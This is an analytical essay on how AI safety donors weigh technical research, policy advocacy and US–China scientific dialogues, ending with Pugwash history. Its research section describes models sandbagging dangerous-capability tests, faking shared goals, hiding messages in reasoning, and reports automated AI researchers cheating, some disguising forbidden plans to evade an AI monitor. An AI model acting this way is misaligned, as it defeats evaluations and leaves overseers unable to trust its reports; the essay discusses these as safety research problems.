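The IDAIS scientists have called for safety cases and mandatory testing, which both depend on knowing how to test a model for the dangers that matter. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025, listed 21 areas where the funder wanted more work. Several of them concern tests that researchers didn't yet know how to do well.

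One technical question is how to find out whether a model can hide its abilities. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose the United States and China agreed to use the same test and to bar companies from releasing any model that can help someone design a pathogen. A model that sandbagged would pass in both countries. The agreement could then do harm, because officials in each country would relax after seeing a worthless certificate.

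Another area is misbehaviour too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million requests, a tester who sends it 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. By the time the public has sent 100 million requests, it will have happened about a hundred times. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to estimate these probabilities from the activity inside the model, without waiting for a failure.

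The same document argues more broadly that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because engineers rely on tested theories of how they work, and that nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that developers "have so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications". If that is still true, a diplomat could persuade two governments to require safe models, but companies couldn't yet deliver them.

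Supporters of research also point out that scientists can publish a method for others to check and build on, which isn't possible with a private conversation in Beijing. A good method is useful even if governments never reach an agreement, since a developer may adopt it out of fear of an accident or a lawsuit. This should appeal to donors who share Sheehan's doubts about binding agreements.

Technical research has drawbacks too. Open Philanthropy concedes that fundamental work often takes years or decades to produce a usable technique. Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Founders Pledge cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This may make models safer, but it certainly makes them more useful, which gives companies a reason to build more of them.

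The need for good tests doesn't prove that research must come before diplomacy. The Venice signatories asked for research on verification, and governments that want an agreement have a reason to pay for the tests it would need. The argument for funding research instead is strongest against a dialogue whose participants keep calling for tests that few people are working on.

### What Coefficient Giving pays for

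Few people worked on technical AI safety research or policy advocacy a decade ago, but that has changed, largely because of one funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, increased its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient says it did so then because, by early 2025, more capable AI had made safety experiments easier to run, and the field had come to lack money and people more than promising research directions.

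Most of the 21 research areas in the 2025 call belong to four groups:

- Attack and defence: one team tries to make an AI system obey a safety rule, and another looks for inputs that make it break the rule.
- Sophisticated misbehaviour: researchers look for the conditions under which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, or hides messages in its written reasoning.
- Transparency: researchers use what happens inside a model to predict, monitor or change its behaviour.
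- Principled trust: researchers look for theories that would justify confidence in a model without anyone having to understand all of it.

Open Philanthropy made these choices with two scenarios in mind. In one, companies and governments give important work to AI agents about as capable as people, and some of the agents have developed goals that conflict with those of their users. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy expected many existing safety techniques to break down in the second scenario, because they rely on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, so the 21 areas aren't a ranking of what matters most.

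Spending has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a wider category that also includes security and training people for the field. Spending in that category rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026. The money includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years.

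Coefficient Giving says that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years, because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and expand. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including bigger budgets for computing power and higher salaries.

It also says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, which complicates the case for a smaller donor. Half a million dollars added to a billion may pay for work that Coefficient would have funded anyway, or help one laboratory hire a researcher away from another. Governments fund the field too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports alignment research, including work by economists on rules and incentives for AI systems. But Coefficient says it still turns down good proposals, so a donor who can find and judge them well could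 make a difference.

### What a research dollar buys when AI does some of the work

If AI systems can do part of the research, money may matter more and the shortage of people less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can, in August, with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

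For each failure, AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel. Each proposed a way to train a small model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. An evaluator scored the result and shared it with the other four researchers, and the cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. The rules banned copying good behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

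The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean. This mean is zero if a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on only one.

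Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers improved the model on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

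Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the automated researchers, however, because they tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while each person had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic's summary reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers only 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Claude's advantage over the best of the six was only 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct contest, and suggest that people should build the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that AI finds.

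Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours cost $960, and one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the chips for training or the staff who designed the experiment. Still, the search for methods has become very cheap. In that search, 30 runs that started from a human idea did only about as well as 30 in which the automated researchers chose their own direction.

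Checking the work is harder. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating. But the monitor used the same model as the agents it was watching, and it relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating and warns that this may not hold for future models. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although it has released the code so that others can repeat the work.

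The biggest limitation is that the agents needed a benchmark to improve on, and none exists for a danger that is new or so rare that nobody has measured it. Chen and colleagues also say their results may not carry over to research that people struggle to judge. Open Philanthropy was most worried about these problems in its call. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks.

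A research dollar therefore buys much more than it used to when the problem is already measurable. But these are also the problems AI companies can most easily fix themselves, and this study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Donors should probably spend less on new ways to reduce sycophancy and more on building tests for dangers that have none, paying for independent checks, and supporting research that can't be guided by a simple score, although this work will still need expensive people.

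### Laws bind companies

A company can ignore a scientific paper or a dialogue's statement, but a law applies to it whether or not its leaders care about safety, and a regulator can punish violations. Funders of advocacy can also see whether a clause their grantee proposed appears in the next draft and whether legislators adopt the final text. They may never know whether the grantee made the difference, because many groups press for the same clause.

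Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors on their giving, put this view into practice in 2024. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor, made these grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
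| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | US–China track 2 dialogues |

The six European groups received 57 per cent of the total and Pacific Forum about 4 per cent. The European Union had already passed the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, but officials still had to work out what it required from the makers of the most capable models. They invited the six groups to help draft a Code of Practice that would explain this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they are obeying the law. A few people with the right expertise could therefore affect what large companies do while the wording was still open.

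Longview gave three reasons for the grants. First, it called expertise for those shaping the law's implementation "both vitally important and legible", meaning that donors could easily see how the work might help. Second, the groups needed money from a variety of sources so that nobody could dismiss them as the voice of one interest. Third, the need was urgent and the fund could pay quickly.

These are good reasons to support the European groups, but none is a comparison with dialogues. The fund's rules also favoured this kind of grant from the start. Longview preferred projects whose theory of change would appeal to many kinds of donor, and projects that benefit from having many donors. A public code of practice fits both criteria very well. Even a very productive confidential meeting with Chinese experts would have difficulty satisfying the first.

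The $50,000 is also a poor guide to what Longview thought of AI dialogues, because Pacific Forum's US–China meetings are about nuclear risk. Founders Pledge, which advised on a $200,000 grant to the same series, describes its subject as strategic nuclear risks, and Chinese delegates at the meetings offered assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Longview's partners also paid for some of the listed projects, including this one, so the fund itself may not have spent exactly $50,000 on it.

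A year later the fund did support US–China discussions on AI and arms control. In an account of its 2025 giving, Longview Philanthropy listed them as policy work, alongside its efforts to shape AI rules in America and Europe, so it evidently didn't see dialogue and policy as rival categories. In the same account, it called American policy advocacy an underfunded priority.

The public fund was a small part of Longview's work. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, it raised $1.5 million in 2025, when Longview directed more than $50 million in total, and Longview is now closing it. Much of the larger sum goes through private channels. In its first nine months, Longview's main private AI fund supported 18 organisations working on "research, engineering, field-building, communications, and advocacy", according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, which doesn't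 list dialogues separately. Without the individual amounts, outsiders can't tell whether the 2024 pattern holds across Longview's giving.

Coefficient Giving also wants more advocacy. The first gap listed in its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* is policy development, advice and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected. Money alone won't fill this gap. Coefficient says that it and other funders receive few promising applications for most of the work they would like to support.

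Legislators can reopen a good law after advocates have won it. Civil society groups have had to organise against what the European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* calls the EU's "deregulation push". A donor who pays to get a clause adopted may have to pay again to defend it, so adoption, though a clear milestone, may not be a lasting success.

### What supporters of dialogues can reply

Published safety methods can easily reach other countries, though supporters of dialogues can argue that research results may not reach the countries that need them. Chen and colleagues released their code, so a Chinese engineer could download it without meeting any American researchers. Several of the models they made safer are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen and a GLM model from Zhipu AI.

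But a developer who downloads a safety method still has to trust it and decide that it is worth the cost. Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. And American officials can't tell from a published method whether Chinese laboratories are using it.

The objection to funding advocacy is that a national law doesn't bind rival states. European rules can apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but they can't make the Chinese or American government test a military system, and they give little protection against a criminal who uses a model released elsewhere. Legislators may also refuse to restrict their own companies if they believe a rival will race ahead. In that case, a dialogue that produces credible evidence of Chinese precautions would help advocates in Washington.

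Supporters of dialogues can also point to Founders Pledge's argument that dialogues influence several governments at once. Whether this makes them a better use of money depends on which danger the donor wants to reduce. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones, that a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of winning a useful rule in one country, and a dialogue has a 2 per cent chance of winning it in each of four. If the rule does the same good in each country, whether or not others adopt it, the campaign is better, with an expected 0.1 rules against 0.08. If the rule achieves almost nothing until rival powers both adopt it, the campaign is worth little alone, and the dialogue could be much better even with a small chance of success. A donor who thinks most of the danger comes from a race between governments therefore has more reason to favour dialogues than one who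 is mainly worried about careless companies.

### Donors who pay for both

Many funders support both dialogues and the alternatives. Jaan Tallinn, for example, backed both IDAIS and Saturn Data's work on AI chips in 2024. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches and written safety specifications among his priorities. The first two need governments to act, while engineers would have to design the others. Dialogues between countries aren't on the list, though a speed limit would be hard to maintain if only one country had it.

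Tallinn's money also supports FAR.AI, the research organisation where the Safe AI Forum began. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund among the organisation's main backers in 2025. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation both contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which pools money for safety research. Packard therefore pays for dialogues directly and for technical research through the pool, although nobody can trace its dollars to a particular laboratory.

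FAR.AI plans to use the money to double its team of about 15 researchers and to develop ways of verifying developers' safety claims, which is close to what the Venice signatories asked for. It also plans "consensus-building forums" for people from industry, universities and government, so a grant to a research organisation may also pay for meetings.

Founders Pledge also funds a mix of work, although it wrote the fullest defence of dialogues. It reports that it coordinated $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment's work on AI competition, which includes track 2 dialogues, and that it and its members gave $550,000 to help start Global Shield, an international advocacy organisation. Coefficient Giving's spending leans heavily towards research, but it welcomed projects in policy, law and international coordination in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance.

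None of these funders has publicly explained its choices by comparing a dialogue with a research project and a campaign, so their portfolios can't be read as rankings. Coefficient Giving's hundreds of millions of dollars for research and $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum don't show that it thinks research is hundreds of times better. It says it has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well, and that it spreads its bets.

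Coefficient's method of allocating money also makes the totals misleading. It has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns across its funds. If it applied the same principle to dialogues and research, the last dollar spent on each would be equally valuable, however different the totals. Research can absorb far more money because a laboratory can always buy more computing power, while the same two groups of scientists can hold only so many useful meetings. In practice the balance is rougher. Coefficient says that staff time limits its giving more than anything else, which may count against small grants that take a long time to investigate, and its chief executive wants to focus less on marginal trade-offs as budgets grow. But a donor who believed that dialogues were the best use of the first $2 million, and research the best use of the next $500 million, would end up with a portfolio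 much like Coefficient's.

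## The case that dialogues can be futile or harmful

Sceptics doubt that dialogues do any good, which is a stronger objection than preferring to fund research or advocacy. They make two separate claims, that dialogues change nothing and that they make matters worse. If a meeting is futile, only the grant is wasted, but a harmful meeting can do far more damage than that. The two claims are also in some tension, because a meeting that no official hears about can't confuse official negotiations, although it could still teach a rival's engineer something useful.

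Much of the public scepticism is about official talks with China, and some of it applies less when the participants are professors. The most detailed accounts of harm come from supporters of dialogues, who wrote them to warn organisers.

### People who can't commit anyone

A professor can't make commitments for a government, and a company's head of research usually can't make them for the company. When such people sign a statement of red lines, governments and companies remain free to cross them. In a 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make the limits of each participant's influence clear, so that nobody feels betrayed when another participant's laboratory does what that participant argued against. This may keep participants on good terms, but it doesn't change what the laboratory does.

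Organisers also choose participants who are likely to agree. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who want to solve the problem, will follow the rules of the meeting and can look beyond official positions. Such people should have a good discussion, but a consensus among them is little evidence of what their absent colleagues think. Guest and colleagues also suggest inviting people with different attitudes to the other country. This would add some China hawks, but not necessarily anyone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated.

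Vague wording makes agreement easier still. Guest and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts by Schuett and others, in which 98 per cent agreed with each of the five most popular precautions, such as outside audits. Schuett's team warned that the survey's abstract descriptions of the precautions may have inflated the agreement. Vague wording could do the same for joint statements. Thirty scientists can all oppose AI systems that "seek power" and still disagree about whether a particular model has done so. Guest and colleagues want dialogues to make such precautions more concrete, but each added detail may give someone a reason not to sign.

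Chinese participants tend to speak frankly only outside the formal sessions. A sceptic might question the value of these remarks, since the speakers can't repeat them in public and each listener chooses which parts to report.

People who have negotiated with China seem to expect less from talks than people who attend unofficial dialogues. For an article in September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial, or track 2, work on AI safety to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. They scored each subject for importance and chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave a better than even chance of progress only to nuclear risk and to using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The track 2 group was more hopeful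 about nearly all twelve subjects.

Kimmel found these thirteen people through his own contacts and referrals, so they aren't a representative sample. The former officials may be more realistic because they have watched talks with China collapse, or too gloomy because most of their experience comes from other subjects.

### Talking as a way of not acting

Some critics think talk takes the place of binding commitments. Kimmel describes China hawks who believe Beijing gains from long negotiations because they delay changes to the status quo. He adds that either government may want to talk without acting, so that it can announce something after a summit, look responsible or put off binding rules. The two sides can also agree on words they understand differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could mean AI that is safe for its users or safe from foreign interference.

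Others worry that talks will produce commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, warns against binding frameworks. It also objects that Beijing limited the substance of earlier official talks by sending foreign ministry staff instead of engineers and scientists, though that objection favours dialogues between scientists.

Dialogue can displace a commitment only if somebody was ready to make one. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Geneva meeting of May 2024 was still the only official US–China dialogue on AI two years later. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that unofficial meetings continued in the meantime. There is little sign that either government was close to accepting limits, which weakens the possible objection that these meetings eased the pressure on them to do so. After Geneva, Karman Lucero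 argued in Project Syndicate that no grand bargain was near and that unofficial channels could achieve much more.

To avoid empty talk, organisers can choose subjects on which both governments have something to gain. In Kimmel's poll, the subjects with the best combined scores for importance and feasibility were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The London dialogue, which was mostly about criminals and terrorists, fits this approach. But an agenda chosen for feasibility may leave out AI systems that escape their makers' control, the subject of the Shanghai dialogue.

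### Leaking knowledge to a rival

Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two kinds of leak in *Topics for track IIs*. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI already is.

Proliferation is hard to avoid because safety methods can also make AI more powerful. For example, interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have helped engineers build models that can handle longer texts. A scientist who explains a safety method in Beijing may therefore help the audience build a more powerful system. Guest and colleagues worry that such leaks could speed up the leading developers, leaving less time for precautions, and enable more groups to build something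 dangerous. Companies that fear leaks may also refuse to send anyone to dialogues.

Participants can disclose secrets deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, by describing what a laboratory is investing in. A rival can then plan around the strengths it learns of and attack the weaknesses, such as unreliable AI in a power grid. It may also act more aggressively once it is more certain of what it faces.

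It is less clear whether disclosure would speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models. In the older one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first. Both models assume that each developer acts as a single, coherent agent maximising its expected benefit, which real companies and governments may not do. Guest and Williams therefore consider national security a sounder reason for concern than racing.

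Organisers can forbid technical specifics, choose guests who will respect the rule, and leave out people who build the most advanced models. Guest and Williams list safer subjects, including outside audits, lessons from national regulation, red lines, and safety methods that add little capability, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving dangerously. Guest and colleagues also think it is easy to exaggerate the danger, because a researcher who wants to share a discovery can publish it. This argument is convincing for most academic work but less so for company secrets. But banning specifics makes it harder for engineers to teach each other better tests, which is one of the main things Sheehan wants from exchanges.

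A request made at a dialogue can cause trouble even if nobody leaks anything. At a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give China access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it could find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the request was not an official Chinese demand but alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. Some Trump administration officials thought it showed that Beijing would use every available route to get the model. 自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a Taiwanese account that credits the New York Times, describes such exchanges as track 2 dialogue. Singapore is one of the neutral places that Guest and colleagues recommend,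 and Anthropic gave nothing away, but the meeting still fed the suspicion that China uses dialogues to obtain American technology.

### Spies and false reports

One person told Ruhl that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. The collectors' reports may reassure Beijing, as Founders Pledge hopes, but they can also include careless remarks about unreleased models or personal information about participants. Attending a dialogue may make someone an easier target for espionage later. Guest and Williams leave that risk out of their analysis and say they would welcome work on it. Rules about the agenda would do little to reduce the risk.

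Governments on both sides can learn from talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that official talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But the exchange may be uneven, because the country that is ahead has more technical knowledge to lose. According to La Nación, American officials have long put the best US models about six months ahead of China's, and some now think the lead is nine months to a year.

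A government can also use a dialogue to spread false information. If Chinese participants exaggerated a military AI programme and the Americans believed them, Washington might hurry to match capabilities that didn't exist. Organisers can warn participants beforehand that some of their counterparts may report everything, ask for evidence, debrief participants, and tell officials which claims came without evidence.

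These precautions should catch simple lies, but they are weaker against true statements that mislead by leaving things out. An organiser who hopes to return to Beijing also has a reason not to accuse the hosts of lying. Comparing claims from several dialogues helps only if the sources are independent, but the same Chinese experts often attend more than one.

### Making powerful AI more attractive

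Guest and colleagues report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen information about catastrophic risk make listeners more eager, at least temporarily, for their own group to develop AI faster. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people who want dialogues to succeed.

They advise facilitators to keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses such as cyberattacks, because discussing national security encourages people to see one country's gain as another's loss. Brookings and Tsinghua can hardly follow this advice, since their dialogue is about national security, and the London statement was largely about cyberattacks. Avoiding military subjects would also exclude much of what officials want to hear about.

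### Getting in the diplomats' way

Founders Pledge warns that a badly run dialogue can "short-circuit" official diplomacy. Suppose a former American official tells Chinese participants that the US government might accept some limit on AI training. The Chinese government could mistake this for an official attempt to test its reaction, and wait for an offer that never comes. Or Chinese negotiators might hold out for the generous terms they have heard from American professors, leaving American diplomats to bargain against their own citizens' proposals.

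This risk has probably grown since the two governments agreed to resume talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the think tank's dialogue with Tsinghua as a place to explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. Once a government has a position, an unofficial delegation can contradict it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new official talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, while China's ambassador hinted at a broader discussion of safety. An American scientist who urged Chinese officials to discuss limits on all advanced AI might therefore seem to support the Chinese agenda over the American one.

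Organisers can make clear that participants speak only for themselves, and can keep governments informed, but Beijing may still misread what a participant says. Keeping a government informed is also difficult when parts of it disagree. Diplomats, for example, may welcome a meeting that security officials dislike.

Some American policymakers complain that the US has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Guest and Williams cite Republicans on the House select committee on China and an interview with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The complaint applies less to private organisers, who can't relax tariffs or export controls. But they can offer prestige by holding a meeting in Beijing, or soften a statement to keep Chinese participants involved.

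### Guilt by association

Scientists can lose influence at home by meeting people from a rival country. Guest and colleagues point out that this happened to some participants in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Founders Pledge quotes a Reagan administration official who called Pugwash figures "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Suspicion of Western peace movements had some basis, because the Soviet and East German secret services funded them and placed agents in them. Scientists who lose their reputation through such meetings also lose influence over safety decisions unrelated to China.

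An American event in April 2026 drew a similar reaction. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four panellists were Chinese: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a national committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, accepts that Americans should discuss AI's effects on children and jobs, but says they shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" in doing so. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, accused Sanders of giving China a say in how America handles AI.

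This event was public, and its host had recently proposed a ban on new data centres, so it probably provoked more hostility than a private meeting of scientists would. But Sobolik objects to discussing American AI policy with people tied to the Chinese state, which many dialogues involve. Chinese institutions are wary too. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to Congress.

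To protect participants, Guest and colleagues suggest keeping who said what confidential, and perhaps publishing only some of the names. But a joint statement gets much of its authority from its signatories, and a secret guest list may look worse if a journalist obtains it. They also suggest inviting people from other countries, so that a dialogue looks less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. But apart from the US and China, India is the only one of the ten largest producers of AI research that isn't a clear US ally, so adding foreign experts may make the meeting seem tilted against China. IDAIS has balanced its locations by alternating between Europe and China, but neither is neutral.

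### Whose money pays for the meeting

Donors can arouse the same suspicions as participants. Officials in Beijing may see Western money as an attempt to slow China down, especially if the donor has also funded security research. Officials in Washington may suspect a foreign donor of trying to slow America down. Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan funders. Founders Pledge suggests donors from neutral countries, or a coalition of funders, which could ease fears that one of them controls the agenda. It also tells organisers to investigate where their money comes from.

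The Safe AI Forum has several funders, but Open Philanthropy and Packard are American, and Jaan Tallinn is from Estonia, a NATO member. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, which Chinese hardliners and American opponents of regulation could both see as a political agenda. Adding similar donors would make the forum less dependent on any one of them, but it would not make the forum look neutral.

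Republicans in Congress have recently called for investigations into foreign money in American disputes about AI:

- In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton urged the Justice Department to investigate a China-linked campaign against AI infrastructure, according to Nomani (2026), in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*.
- That month, Republican chairmen also asked the FBI and the president's science advisers about foreign efforts to block data centres, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*.
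- In September, the House committee chairmen Jason Smith and John Moolenaar asked the Treasury and the tax authorities whether charities or donor-advised funds had concealed foreign-directed money, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026).

These requests concern opposition to data centres, especially by groups that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. They don't target dialogues, but suspicion could spread to them. Fox News' *Chinese propaganda, Singham network, foreign dark money linked to campaigns* describes a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that both groups of House chairmen have cited. The report treats money from Swiss and British billionaires as a form of foreign influence and criticises the Sanders panel. An investigator with the same concerns might notice that an Estonian donor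 has paid for meetings with Chinese scientists, partly through another charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes those grants, which is a good answer to any charge of concealment. But the funders have said so little about why they made the grants that a hostile reader could easily assume a sinister purpose.

Some politicians in both parties support talking to China about AI. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, says an official AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supports having one. In September 2026, 29 House Democrats called for "sustained and substantive" talks (Anews, *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China*, 2026). In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, also a Democrat, argued that China fears rogue AI agents as much as America does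 (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). But politicians who want their government to talk to China may still object when private donors pay others to do it.

That objection has a basis in American law. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for citizens to conduct certain negotiations with foreign governments without authority. Prosecutors have hardly ever used it, and nobody has been convicted under it. A scientist who explains AI risks to Chinese officials probably faces little legal risk, but one who tried to bargain with them over export controls would face more. Founders Pledge advises organisers to make clear that their dialogues are unofficial and to keep the American government informed. But informing the government does not authorise the dialogue, and a politician can damage it by accusing participants of breaking the Logan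 Act, even if nobody is prosecuted.

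## Whether past dialogues changed decisions

A dialogue's outputs are its meetings, signatures and briefings, while an outcome is a decision that a government or company would otherwise have made differently. To credit a dialogue with an outcome, a historian has to show that participants learned something or changed their minds there, that they told people in power, and that those people acted differently as a result. Letters and memoirs often record a change of mind, but there is no record of what a leader would have done without the dialogue.

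Funders most often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy paid the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, to review the literature on them. Holden Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, thought the review made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics, but noted that it was only a literature review and that he had not seen a highly detailed case for the conferences' impact. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". Both assessments could be right if Pugwash had a large effect once or twice in seventy years.

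### Black boxes and the test ban

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion from far away, but experts could not always tell it from an earthquake. The Western governments wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites, and the Soviet government resisted.

That September, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference signed a statement proposing a way round the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962) described the plan two months later. Engineers would install a large network of sealed, unmanned seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". An international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse their records. With so much more data, the authority would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

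Governments took up the idea quickly. By November, Soviet officials had repeatedly shown interest, and American officials were studying it but worried about installing the boxes and making them tamper-proof. In December, a questioner in the British Parliament mentioned a Soviet proposal to place three boxes on Soviet territory and give international staff access to them (Hansard, 1962). The minister replied that such stations could help detect explosions and, to some extent, distinguish them from earthquakes, but that some inspections would still be necessary.

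The boxes then became part of the bargaining. In early 1963, FAS reported that the Soviet Union favoured them as a way out of the impasse, while the United States saw them only as a supplement to inspections. Press reports suggested that Washington might accept fewer inspections if the rest of the system was "foolproof". In a later exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*, a British MP said the deadlock was between three inspections and seven or eight. He suggested nine or ten automatic stations and fewer inspections.

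The two sides never resolved their disagreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. The boxes were for detecting underground tests, so nobody needed them to monitor the treaty.

Even so, Founders Pledge reports that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. Ruhl thinks the proposal moved the deadlocked talks forward even though it did not end up in the treaty.

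This is good evidence of policy transfer, because people wrote it down at the time. An idea from a statement that six scientists signed in September was on the negotiators' agenda within months. This record is weaker evidence that the dialogue changed the result. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, between the scientists' statement and the Soviet offer. Kennedy and Khrushchev called for new efforts at arms control in their letters about Cuba, and the United Nations was also pressing for a ban. Leaders frightened by Cuba might have settled for a partial treaty even if nobody had proposed a black box.

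According to FAS, American negotiators had already suggested that unmanned stations might supplement international control posts and inspections, so the idea did not originate at Pugwash. The Soviet signatures were new, but the Soviet scientists may well have checked with their government before signing a proposal about monitoring Soviet territory. If they did, Moscow may have been using the conference to try out a position it was already considering. That would still have been useful to the negotiators, but the scientists would not have changed their government's mind.

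### How an argument against missile defence reached Moscow

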